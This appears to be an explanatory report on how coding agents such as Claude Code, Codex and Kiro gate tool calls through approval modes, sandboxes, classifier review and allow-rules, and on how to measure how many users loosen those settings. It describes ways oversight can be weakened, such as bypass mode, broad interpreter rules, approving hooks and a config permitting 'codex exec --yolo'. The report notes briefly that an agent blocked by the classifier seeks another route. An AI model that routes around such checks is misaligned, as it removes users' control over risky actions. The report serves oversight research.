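# Measuring how many agent users keep or override default approval settings

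## Approval settings and the ways users change them

An approval setting determines which of an AI agent's actions need a person's permission before they run. The settings described here are for coding agents, which use a language model to work on a software project at a developer's request. Each time the agent reads or edits a file, runs a command on the developer's computer or fetches a web page, it makes a tool call. A mistaken tool call can be harmless, but it can also delete a day's work or leak a password. Coding agents therefore stop before some calls and show a permission prompt, where the user can allow or refuse the action.

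Every product ships with a default approval setting, and many users change it. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes this pattern among users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. When fixing a failing test, Kiro would stop to ask for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. After enough of these stops, many users turned approvals off altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also switched from a default that frustrated them to a mode without any checks.

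Counting the users who keep the default approval settings is hard because these products have no single approval switch. What happens to a tool call depends on saved rules, the session's mode, any sandbox around the command, and settings files that the user may never have opened.

### One tool call, from request to execution

Before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a command, it checks the command against the permission rules in force. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the command run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if another rule is more specific. For example, a deny rule for all `npm` commands, written `Bash(npm *)`, stops Claude Code from running a project's test suite with `npm test`,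 even if someone has saved an allow rule for that exact command.

Claude Code matches rules against the text of the command but allows for some variants, so a rule for `npm test *` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. If the agent joins several commands together, each one needs its own permission, so a rule that allows the tests does not allow a deletion joined to them. The software, not the language model, applies these rules, so plain-language instructions to the model cannot widen them.

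If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* reproduces the prompt for this command, which shows the description "Run the test suite", the command, and four possible answers. The user can allow the command once, allow it and choose "don't ask again", which saves an allow-rule for `npm test *`, allow it and switch the whole session to auto mode, or refuse. The second and third answers also loosen the approval setting, though a user in a hurry may not think of either as changing a setting.

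In other modes, a second model may decide whether to allow the same command in the user's place, or the command may run immediately without review.

### Permission modes

Manual mode is stricter than the alternatives, but it does not require approval for every tool call. File reads inside the project and a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, run without a prompt. Edits, most other commands and most web requests require approval. Claude Code's configuration still calls manual mode `default`, although it is no longer the mode the product uses when the user hasn't chosen one. A settings file containing `"defaultMode": "default"` therefore belongs to someone who has explicitly chosen manual mode.

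Accept-edits mode skips prompts for file edits and for common filesystem commands, such as `mkdir` and `mv`, within the project's directories. It suits people who prefer to read the changes afterwards. Running the test suite would still trigger a prompt, since `npm test` is neither an edit nor one of those commands.

In a classifier-reviewed mode, a second model, rather than the user, allows or blocks actions. Claude Code's version is auto mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as running everything without asking, with background safety checks. According to the document's September 2026 version, saved rules apply first, then read-only actions and ordinary edits in the project pass without review, and the classifier judges only what remains. When it blocks a call, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude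 Code goes back to prompting the user.

Unlike manual mode, auto mode ignores saved allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one for every shell command or every Python command. A narrow rule like `Bash(npm test)` still applies, so if a user has saved it, the agent can run the test suite without review by the classifier.

Kiro's equivalent, "Approve for me", also first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, and sends only actions that no rule covers to a reviewing model. Giri and Raina explain that Kiro then runs the action, blocks it, or prompts the user if the model cannot decide.

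In bypass mode, an agent runs tool calls without asking for approval. The mode is called `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code and `trust-all-tools` in Kiro. In Claude Code, deny rules still block calls, ask rules still prompt the user, and a command that would delete a critical directory triggers a prompt unless the user has also turned off that protection. Allow rules have no effect because there is nothing left for them to permit.

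### Why a sandbox is a separate control

Approval determines whether a command may start. A sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system, limits which files and network addresses the command can reach once running. Codex configures the two separately. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, likewise presents the filesystem and network limits as user-controlled.

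The sandbox greatly affects how many prompts users see. Under Codex's standard preset, the agent reads, edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, and stops only when it needs the network or a file elsewhere. The test suite would run without a prompt unless a test tried to reach the internet. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand. They add that the ratio depends on the work and the configuration. A Codex user on the default and a Claude Code user in manual mode can do identical work and answer very different numbers of prompts, so a low prompt rate alone is poor evidence that a user has loosened their approval settings.

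Users can also loosen one control while tightening the other. Codex lets them combine an approval policy of `never` with a read-only sandbox for automated runs, so that the agent never prompts and can only read. The setting OpenAI calls full access combines the same policy with no sandbox. Anyone who counted `never` as a sign of loose supervision would therefore group the most confined sessions with the least confined ones. Auto-review, the classifier-reviewed option in Codex, changes only the reviewer and keeps the same filesystem and network limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

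Turning on Claude Code's optional sandbox can also reduce approval prompts. If the user leaves the sandbox's auto-allow option at the default, most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even in manual mode. The mode recorded in a log would stay the same, although many of the prompts had disappeared.

### Which setting wins

Settings from several sources can apply to one session. Claude Code reads a user's own file (`~/.claude/settings.json`), a project file that colleagues share through version control (`.claude/settings.json`), a personal file for one project (`.claude/settings.local.json`), and managed settings, which an organisation's administrator imposes.

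Managed settings have the highest precedence for permission rules, and even command-line arguments cannot override them. If a settings file at any level denies a tool, no other level can allow it. In Anthropic's example, a project's deny rule overrides a user's own settings that permit the same action. A user's deny rule likewise overrides a project's permission.

The starting mode follows a different order. In the September 2026 documentation, a terminal session used the mode set by a launch flag if there was one, then a saved `defaultMode`, then the built-in default. A project's or administrator's saved value overrode the user's. An administrator who saves a starting mode therefore sets where sessions begin, but users can still switch afterwards. To make a mode unavailable, the administrator has to disable it with `disableBypassPermissionsMode` or `disableAutoMode`.

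A shared project file cannot make Claude Code start in bypass or `auto` mode. If the file sets bypass as the starting mode, Claude Code ignores the value and starts in manual mode. Allow-rules in the same file do take effect once the user has accepted a dialogue saying that they trust the folder. A count of shared files that set bypass mode would therefore measure what the people who wrote them wanted, not how many sessions start in that mode.

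### Defaults in December 2026

The table lists the default approval settings of three coding agents and how each applies to the test suite when no saved rule covers it. The Codex rows are based on OpenAI's May 2026 documentation.

| Product and situation | Default approval setting | What happens to `npm test` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code v2.1.283 or later, interactive terminal or VS Code session | Auto mode | The classifier allows or blocks it |
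| Codex on the user's computer, folder under version control | Sandbox limited to the workspace; prompts on request, answered by the user | It runs in the sandbox; a prompt appears if it needs the network |
| Codex on the user's computer, folder without version control | Read-only sandbox recommended at launch; prompts on request | A prompt appears |
| Kiro | "Approve for me" off | A prompt appears |

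VS Code, in the first row, is a widely used code editor for which Anthropic makes an extension. On versions of Claude Code before v2.1.283, auto mode is the default only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so whether a behaviour is an override depends on the version and the plan. Other exceptions in September 2026 were non-interactive runs, the first session after some installations, and sessions on machines that could not fetch Anthropic's feature flags, all of which started in manual mode. A session that began in manual mode is therefore weak evidence that its user chose it.

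The direction of an override also depends on the default. A Claude Code user who selects manual mode today is tightening the setting, but a year earlier manual mode was the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for most subscribers in August. The change did not affect pinned defaults, the starting modes that users had set explicitly. In Kiro, switching on "Approve for me" loosens the setting for someone who used to answer every prompt and tightens it for someone who used to run `trust-all-tools`.

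### Six ways to depart from a default

A developer who launches Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag gets bypass mode for that session only, and the saved starting mode does not change. The first time someone opens an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a warning and, according to Anthropic, saves the user's acceptance to their settings. A scan of settings files could find people who have accepted the warning at least once. But it would not show how many sessions they ran in bypass mode, and it would miss anyone who used the flag only in non-interactive runs, where no warning appears. To calculate the share of sessions started in bypass mode, an analyst needs telemetry (usage records that a product sends to its vendor or to the customer's own logging system) that includes the starting mode of every session.

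Recording only the mode in which a session starts misses later changes. Pressing Shift+Tab in a terminal moves Claude Code from one mode to the next, and approving a plan or choosing "switch to auto mode" in a prompt also changes the mode. A session can begin in manual mode and run nearly all its commands in auto mode. Users can enter bypass mode only if they enabled it at launch, and one flag makes it available without starting the session in it. To capture these changes, the log has to record the mode at each tool call, or at least each switch and its time.

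A saved starting mode is the easiest override to find because it stays in a settings file until someone removes it. But the terminal's settings files do not cover every way of using the product. The VS Code extension has its own setting, `claudeCode.initialPermissionMode`. If it is not set, the extension reuses the mode the user last picked from its menu, with some exceptions. The desktop app remembers a choice for each folder, which takes precedence over the saved default.

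Hand-written allow-rules do not change the mode. A user in manual mode with a rule that allows every Python command still counts as a manual-mode user on any measure of modes, even though a Python script can do almost anything. To find these users, a researcher has to read the rules and judge how broad each one is. The researcher also has to check which mode the rules operate in, because auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the file. Some users instead write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can approve the call without a prompt. A search of the allow-rules alone would not find the hook.

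When a user clicks "don't ask again" in Claude Code, what gets saved depends on what they were approving. For a shell command or a web domain, Claude Code writes an allow-rule to the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`, and the rule applies to every later session in that repository. For a file edit, the permission lasts only until the session ends and isn't written to the file. Counting saved rules also doesn't give the number of clicks, because approving one compound command can save as many as five rules. Searches of public code will seldom find these rules, since the local file is normally the user's own and stays out of version control. A log of how users answered each prompt gives a direct count of clicks, including those for edits.

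Users can inherit looser settings without loosening anything themselves. A developer who downloads a project and accepts the trust dialogue takes on its allow-rules, and an employee takes on whatever the administrator has deployed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes parts of the company's own configuration, which turns on Auto-review and restricts Codex to the two sandboxed modes. Telemetry from a machine set up this way would show a departure from Codex's default that the user had not chosen. To separate such cases from personal choices, an analyst must know which file supplied the value or ask the user whether they chose it.

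## Choosing what to count

Suppose 100 developers use the same coding agent for a week. Ten of them run 40 sessions each in bypass mode, with 200 tool calls per session. The other 90 run four sessions each in manual mode, with 50 tool calls per session. Bypass mode's share is 10% if an analyst counts users, 53% (400 of 760) if they count sessions, and 82% (80,000 of 98,000) if they count tool calls.

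### Users, sessions and tool calls

For any setting and any stated period, the three shares are:

$$\text{user share}=\frac{\text{active users with the setting}}{\text{all active users}}$$

$$\text{session share}=\frac{\text{sessions that start in the setting}}{\text{all sessions}}$$

$$\text{action share}=\frac{\text{tool calls under the setting}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

The share of users suits questions about people, such as how many developers an employer would affect by disabling bypass mode. The share of sessions shows how often work begins in that mode. The share of actions suits questions about exposure to risk, since any tool call can go wrong, but a few busy users can account for most of the actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled individual tool calls from customers' agents, acknowledges that its sample over-represents deployments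 that make many calls in sequence. Trębacz and colleagues instead count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to report what share of Codex use inside OpenAI runs in Auto-review mode.

Each developer in the example sticks to one mode, but real users switch, so the analyst has to decide how to count someone who ran one session out of twenty in bypass mode. The analyst can count everyone with at least one bypass session, everyone who used bypass mode for most of their sessions, or everyone whose saved starting mode is bypass. The first count is higher than the second, and it grows as the time window gets longer.

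There are also two ways to average over sessions. If there are $K$ users, and user $i$ runs $s_i$ sessions, of which $b_i$ start in bypass mode, the two averages are:

$$\text{pooled share}=\frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i s_i}\qquad\text{average of users' shares}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\frac{b_i}{s_i}$$

The pooled share in the example is 53%. The average of users' shares is 10%, because ten users have a share of 100% and ninety have a share of zero. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, call an average of users' averages a double average and note that it usually differs from the pooled figure. The phrase "average share of sessions in bypass mode" could describe either.

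A pooled share also has a wider margin of error than the number of sessions suggests. Suppose the 100 developers are a random sample from a large company. Treating the 760 sessions as independent gives a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points. But sessions by the same person tend to be alike, and in this example they all use the same mode. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) calls a share of this kind a ratio metric, a ratio of two counts per user, and treats only the totals for each user as independent. The delta method, an approximation that Deng and colleagues apply to such ratios, then gives the standard error as

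$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\bar{s}\sqrt{K}}\;\text{SD}(b_i-R\,s_i)$$

where $R$ is the pooled share, $\bar{s}$ is the mean number of sessions per user, and SD is the standard deviation across users. With $R=0.526$, $\bar{s}=7.6$ and a standard deviation of 6.3, the standard error is about 8 points and the margin about 16. The company's true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 69%.

### Ever used and currently in use

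Some figures count users who have ever loosened a setting, and others count those who have it loosened now:

$$\text{ever share}=\frac{\text{active users who have loosened the setting at least once}}{\text{all active users}}$$

$$\text{current share}=\frac{\text{active users who have it loosened on the counting date}}{\text{all active users}}$$

Someone who tries bypass mode once stays in the "ever" count permanently, even if they go back to manual mode the same day. In a fixed group of users, that count can never fall. Suppose two of the 100 developers, picked at random each week, use bypass mode for only one session. The share using it in any given week is always 2%, but the expected number who have ever used it after $t$ weeks is $100\times(1-0.98^t)$, which comes to 41 after half a year and 65 after a year. A chart of the "ever" count would show rapid growth while behaviour stayed the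 same. The percentage of users who have ever tried it can still fall if many new users join.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of users "have used" bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure combines two behaviours and appears to count anyone who has ever done either, so it can't show how many people work that way now. A share of this kind is more useful for estimating how many users have found a looser option and know how to turn it on.

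Current use can be ambiguous too. An allow-rule saved a year ago still applies, even if its owner hasn't opened that project since. Counting the rule therefore measures what the agent is permitted to do. Its recent behavior can be measured by counting the calls that matched the rule in the past week.

### Work that runs without a prompt

Two further measures count what happened during the work, whatever the mode:

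$$\text{no-approval session share}=\frac{\text{sessions in which the user approved nothing by hand}}{\text{all sessions}}$$

$$\text{unasked action share}=\frac{\text{tool calls that ran without asking a person}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

A session may have no approvals because nothing in it needed one. If a developer in manual mode asks how a function works, the agent may read five files, search the project and answer without triggering an approval prompt. A session also has no approvals if the user refused every request, even though that user was supervising closely. Anthropic's autonomy study describes experienced users as increasingly letting Claude run "without any manual approval". To interpret a measure like that, readers need to know whether it includes sessions in which no action required approval.

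Short sessions will often contain no approval prompts by chance. Suppose 15% of tool calls trigger one, close to the rate that Giri and Raina report for Kiro. If calls were independent, a session with $n$ calls would have no prompts with probability $0.85^n$, which is 44% for five calls and 4% for twenty. Some sessions consist entirely of reading, so sessions without prompts would be more common than this.

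Extending the 100-user example to all these measures requires three more assumptions. First, 30 of the 90 manual-mode developers once tried bypass mode and went back to manual mode. Second, 60 of the 360 manual-mode sessions contained only reading, and each of the others included at least one approval. Third, 15% of the 18,000 tool calls in those 360 sessions, or 2,700, triggered a prompt.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
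|---|---|---|
| Users who have ever used bypass mode | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Users currently in bypass mode | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Sessions that start in bypass mode | 400 of 760 | 53% |
| Sessions with no approval by hand | 460 of 760 | 61% |
| Tool calls in bypass mode | 80,000 of 98,000 | 82% |
| Tool calls that ran without asking a person | 95,300 of 98,000 | 97% |

The 97% needs a baseline for comparison. If all 100 developers had worked in manual mode with the same prompt rate, 85% of tool calls would still have run without an approval prompt. In the Codex illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the corresponding figure is 93% for a user who approves actions by hand, because so much of the work stays inside the sandbox.

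An analyst can remove this baseline by counting only the tool calls that would have triggered a prompt under the default. If 15% of the bypass users' calls would have needed approval in manual mode, then 12,000 calls skipped a prompt and 2,700 triggered one. The share that skipped is again 82%, but it would be zero if nobody had loosened their settings. The calculation requires logs detailed enough to check each call against the default rules.

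Classifier-reviewed modes add another possible denominator. In the same Codex illustration, the reviewing model denied seven actions, which is 1% of the 720 it reviewed but 0.07% of all 10,000. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has its own mode called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in the mode include at least one interruption. These two figures aren't interchangeable, because one is a share of reviewed actions and the other is a share of chats.

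### Which sessions to include

An unattended job, such as a nightly script on a build server, has nobody to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code v2.1.302 and later starts such runs in manual mode unless someone has set another mode. It then denies any call that needs approval, unless an allow-rule, a hook or the program that launched the agent approves it. The run's log contains no manual approvals, even though the agent could do little beyond reading and what someone had authorised in advance.

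Unattended jobs can also inflate the total number of sessions. If a build server had run 500 manual-mode jobs during the example week, bypass mode's share of sessions would have been 32% instead of 53%, even though no developer had changed how they worked. Interactive sessions are therefore a better basis for studying how people supervise agents. An organisation that wants to know how much its agents do with nobody present should count unattended jobs too, preferably as a separate figure.

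"Session" also needs a definition. Claude Code's session counter goes up when a user resumes earlier work, although the resumed session can keep its old ID. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the counter also includes launches of a dashboard for managing agents. These are not conversations, and Anthropic recommends filtering them out.

Whether to separate sandboxed sessions depends on the study's question. Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. OpenAI suggests running Codex with full access inside a container when the container is the intended security boundary. A developer who follows this advice may look the same in the agent's log as one who uses bypass mode on a laptop that stores passwords. Combining the two is reasonable in a study of how often people answer prompts. A study of exposure should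 report them separately, even if that requires data on the machine as well as the agent.

### Starting mode or time in a mode

Each session's starting mode is easy to count, but that count misses any switches during the session. Measuring the time spent in each mode captures the switches but includes idle time, so a session left open over lunch adds an hour to whichever mode was active. Counting the tool calls in each mode avoids both problems.

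A mode's name may not fully describe how it behaves. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent is supposed to research and propose changes before making any. But if bypass mode is available in an interactive terminal session, commands run during planning skip the usual prompts. An analyst who classified all plan-mode calls as supervised would miscount those commands.

### Active choices and the direction of an override

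A looser setting has the same effect on the agent whether the user chose it or inherited it from an administrator or a shared project file. A measure of exposure should therefore count both, while a measure of preference should count only settings users chose themselves, through a launch flag, their own settings file or an answer to a prompt. Staying on the default is weaker evidence of preference, because some users may never have looked at the setting.

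When a vendor changes the default, the override rate can change even if users don't change their settings. Suppose the default in the 100-user example was manual mode, and the vendor then made auto mode the default. If all 100 developers kept working as before, the override rate would jump from 10% to 100%, with ten developers on a looser setting than the new default and 90 on a stricter one. Reporting looser and stricter overrides separately shows this split.

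Users of the same product can also have different defaults. Gomes and McPeak say that Auto-review is the default for new Cursor users, while existing users have to enable it in settings. Whether using it counts as an override therefore depends on when someone joined.

Some changes loosen approval in one respect and tighten it in another. If a Claude Code user in manual mode has an allow-rule for every Python command, switching to auto mode removes most prompts but means the classifier reviews those commands. The analyst should record such a user's mode and rules separately.

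### Checklist for a published percentage

Giri and Raina specify that their figures cover one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line tool. Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code describes its sample as about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anyone publishing a percentage about approval settings should give at least this much detail, plus the version and the default. The table applies the full checklist to the 53% in the invented example.

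| What to state | Entry for the 53% figure |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The invented agent's terminal version 3.1 |
| Default in force | Manual mode for every user throughout the week |
| Unit, and what qualifies | One session, which qualifies if it starts in bypass mode, whoever chose the setting |
| Denominator | All 760 interactive sessions run by the 100 active users |
| Time window | Seven days, 2–8 November 2026 |
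| Exclusions | Unattended jobs and dashboard launches; sandboxed sessions stay in |

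## What vendors have published about their users

The most precise public figures on how many people loosen their agents' approval settings come from Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic published a curve for Claude Code in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. In August, it added figures on saved rules and bypass mode when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Giri and Raina gave one figure for Amazon's Kiro in November. In April, Trębacz and colleagues described the settings of OpenAI's own staff but gave no percentages.

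| Source and date | Figure | Share of what | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions | Interactive Claude Code sessions | "Full auto-approve" |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | "A majority" | Tokens in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI | Auto-review mode |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | "A sizable minority" | Codex users inside OpenAI | A rule allowing every command that begins with `python` |
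| Anthropic, August 2026 (June data) | 49.5% | Active command-line users | A manually created allow-rule for shell commands |
| Same | 5% | Apparently the same users | A rule allowing any shell command |
| Same | Another 43% | Apparently the same users | A rule for an interpreter, such as Python |
| Same | 62% | "Users" | Have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command |
| Same | 25% | Interactive sessions | Start in bypass mode |
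| Giri and Raina, November 2026 | 13.4% | Interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line tool, one week | Start with `trust-all-tools` on |

### Auto-approval among new and experienced users

In its February study, Anthropic counted the sessions that ran on "full auto-approve" and sorted them by how many sessions the user had already run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The data cover all interactive use of Claude Code, but only by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

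The study does not define full auto-approve in its main text or footnotes, and Anthropic leaves further detail on its methods to a separate appendix. The closest thing to a definition is the phrase "without any manual approval" in the chart caption, which does not specify whether sessions with nothing to approve count. If they do, the curve would depend on the kind of work people did as well as on their settings.

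The percentages come from a line that Anthropic smoothed with LOWESS, a method that fits a small regression around each point of the curve and gives the nearest data the most weight. The bandwidth is 0.15, so each fit uses the nearest 15% of the data. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 10 to 100 sessions is the same as from 100 to 1,000. A line that climbs steadily on this chart therefore represents a change that slows with each additional session.

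The curve includes everyone in the sample at its left-hand end but only the heaviest users at its right-hand end. The study appeared 152 days after the sign-up cut-off, so even someone who joined on the first eligible day had to average nearly five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750.

For this reason the curve can rise even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 90% of new users are casual, auto-approve 18% of their sessions and stop before their fiftieth session. The other 10% auto-approve 42% of their sessions from the first day and continue to 750 sessions. If people in both groups initially run the same number of sessions each, the curve begins at about 20% and ends at 42%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust". That may well be right, but confirming it would require following the same people from their early sessions to their later ones.

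As a second explanation, Anthropic suggests that part of the rise may come from people configuring the product to suit preferences they already had, since manual approval was the default at the time. A user who always wanted fewer prompts but took a few weeks to find the setting would look the same on the curve as one who slowly came to trust the agent.

The study doesn't give a single share for all sessions. That number would depend on how sessions divide between new and experienced users, and fast growth would pull it towards the 20% end. Anthropic notes in the study that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

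### Saved rules and bypass mode in June 2026

The August figures describe Claude Code as of June, when manual mode was still the default. Nearly half of active command-line users (49.5%) had manually created an allow-rule for Bash, the tool through which Claude Code runs shell commands. Five per cent allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have rules for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node.js that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic calls these interpreter rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command.

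Anthropic doesn't state what the 5% and the 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, then 48% of those users had an almost unlimited rule and only 1.5% had nothing but narrower ones. About 97% of the people who wrote a rule would then have written a very broad one, which is surprising given how ordinary it is to allow only one project's tests. If they are shares of the people who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had an almost unlimited one, half as many as under the first reading. The wording favours the first reading, since the sentence begins with active users and names no other group.

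"Manually created" rules are also hard to identify, because an allow-rule saved by clicking "don't ask again" can be identical to one that somebody typed. Anthropic describes the clicks as "beyond allow-rules", so the 49.5% presumably excludes them. To exclude them reliably, Anthropic would have to record where each rule came from, and it doesn't explain in the announcement how it did so. If some clicks were counted, the 49.5% would include people who never opened a settings file.

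Anthropic also does not define "active". Heavy users would make up a larger share of daily active users than of monthly active users, and they have had more chances to write a rule.

Anthropic defines the denominator of the 62% even less precisely, attributing the figure to "users" without specifying "active" or "CLI". It may refer to the same command-line users as the 49.5%, or to everyone who uses Claude Code, including people who work in the desktop app.

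If both figures cover the same population, at most 38% of people had never used bypass mode and never clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Some of them may have written a rule by hand, so the share who had done none of the three is probably lower, and the published numbers don't rule out zero. This is the closest any vendor has come to reporting how many users kept the default approval settings. The standard is strict, because one click to stop Claude Code asking about `npm test` excludes someone from the 38%, even if they still read every other prompt.

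### How 25% of sessions fits with 62% of users

The two numbers can both be correct, because one counts sessions and the other counts users. Suppose 1,000 users run 16,000 sessions in a month, and 4,000 of those sessions, or 25%, start in bypass mode. Those 4,000 sessions could all come from 80 people who run 50 sessions each and always start in bypass mode. Another 540 people might have tried the mode once last year, or clicked "don't ask again" at some point, but otherwise work in manual mode. Anthropic's combined category would then include 620 people, or 62% of users.

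In another version, each of the 1,000 users runs 16 sessions, and the same 620 people start about 40% of their sessions in bypass mode. The published figures would again be 25% and 62%. But the share of users who worked in bypass mode during the month would be 8% in the first version and 62% in the second. Anthropic hasn't published that share, and readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

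Data from Cursor suggest that a small group of users could account for many of the bypass sessions. Cursor reports that the most active 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over a recent four-week period. If Claude Code's sessions were as concentrated as Cursor's tokens, fewer than 4% of users could produce a quarter of all sessions. Sessions are probably less concentrated than tokens, since heavy users tend to run longer sessions as well as more of them. Even so, the share of developers who bypass approvals could be far from the 25% reported for sessions.

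In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports Cursor data on unreviewed code. The heading says that developers accept almost half of AI changes without manual review, but the sentence below it says that around 40% of developers no longer check the code personally, which is a share of people rather than changes. The two shares are easy to confuse in retelling, but they could differ widely because Cursor's top 1% of users each generate as much code as about 45 median users, according to the newsletter.

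### Kiro's week, and which figures are comparable

Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line tool started with `trust-all-tools` on. Their sample covered one week, which they don't identify. The figure excludes Kiro's editor and web versions. It also doesn't count people who turned the setting on during a session, or people who avoided prompts by approving tools in advance in a custom agent, an option Giri and Raina mention.

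The post describes the sample as "internal data". This most likely means Amazon's records of Kiro users in general, but it could mean only Amazon employees, who also use Kiro. A later passage on "Approve for me" is explicitly about internal use, but the post doesn't specify whether the 13.4% figure is too.

Kiro's prompt rate has a similar gap. The tool asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls in the same week, but Giri and Raina don't say whether they counted calls from sessions running `trust-all-tools`, which would produce no prompts. If they did, and those sessions accounted for 13.4% of calls, the prompt rate in the remaining sessions would have been about 18%. The rate would have been higher if the `trust-all-tools` sessions were longer than average.

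The 13.4% for Kiro and the 25% for Claude Code are the most comparable figures in the table. Both measure the share of interactive sessions that start in a mode with almost no prompts. One could reasonably conclude that starting in bypass mode was common in both companies' products, though far from universal. It would go too far to say that Claude Code's users are twice as willing to work without prompts, because the figures come from different months and Kiro's covers only a command-line tool, while Anthropic doesn't limit the 25% to one. Claude Code also offered auto mode in June as an alternative to bypass mode, whereas Kiro's customers got "Approve for me" only on the day the 13.4% appeared.

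Comparing the 25% with Anthropic's own February curve is less safe, although both concern the same product. The change from "over 40%" in February to "25%" in August doesn't necessarily mean that people had become more cautious. A manual-mode session in which saved rules covered every command might count as full auto-approve in February, but it would not count as a bypass session in June. The 40% also describes a small group of very heavy users, while the 25% covers all users.

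OpenAI's python rules and Anthropic's interpreter rules reflect nearly the same habit. Trębacz and colleagues report finding a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another copy of the agent without approvals or a sandbox. A broad rule in Codex lets commands run outside the sandbox, while in Claude Code it removes a prompt. The two companies found the same shortcut independently, one among a single company's staff and the other among a large customer base, which makes it more credible that broad interpreter rules are widespread. However, "a sizable minority" is too vague to confirm a figure of 43%.

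OpenAI reports that Auto-review accounts for the majority of tokens at a workplace whose published configuration turns it on. The figure therefore reflects the company's policy as well as its employees' preferences. No other vendor has published a comparable figure.

### Vendors without comparable figures

OpenAI's April account gives no share for Codex users outside the company. In mid-2026, OpenAI published a larger study of Codex usage with researchers from three universities. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes its main measure, the share of tokens that people produced with Codex rather than ChatGPT. This was 99.8% for OpenAI's employees, 63% for outside organisations and 16.5% for individuals. These figures measure how far people have moved from chatbots to agents, but not how many kept the default approval setting, since a person can produce all their tokens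 in Codex and still approve each request by hand.

Cursor's Insights page reports a good deal about its users' habits but gives no breakdown by run mode, Cursor's name for the approval setting. It reports, for example, that 86.6% of its most engaged group started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of a middle group. Gomes and McPeak report how often Auto-review interrupts the people who have it on, but they don't give a breakdown by run mode either.

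Any run-mode figure from Cursor would need careful reading, because many people counted under Auto-review might have meant only to approve one command. *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the company's forum about a version from July 2026, concerns a user whose setting kept changing back to Auto-review. According to the reply, the approval card for a terminal command had an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking it changed their run mode, and the change persisted.

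GitHub collects data on mode use for at least part of its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026) announced that companies could track their employees' use of plan mode. A search found no public figures on approval settings from GitHub, Microsoft or Google, but it was not exhaustive.

Two other statistics about GitHub could be mistaken for approval figures. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that someone can review before it joins a project's code, so this figure measures how much agents produce. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by Copilot whose session records were public, and found that 58% involved no human intervention.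 Where developers did step in, the median was two rounds of exchange with the agent. The study measured whether people redirected the work on a pull request, regardless of the rules that governed the agent's individual commands.

The search found no figures for the share of users on each approval setting in any office or browser agent. According to an update to the August announcement, auto mode was scheduled to become the default in most of Anthropic's other apps in late October 2026, but the data in the article are for Claude Code only.

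The nearest substitute is in Anthropic's February study, which also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. Nearly half were for software engineering, and the rest were for fields such as customer service, sales and finance. A model classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Both estimates also describe how companies designed their agents. A travel firm's booking agent, for example, may ask for confirmation because the firm built it that way, with no setting for the customer to change.

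### What vendors gain from publishing

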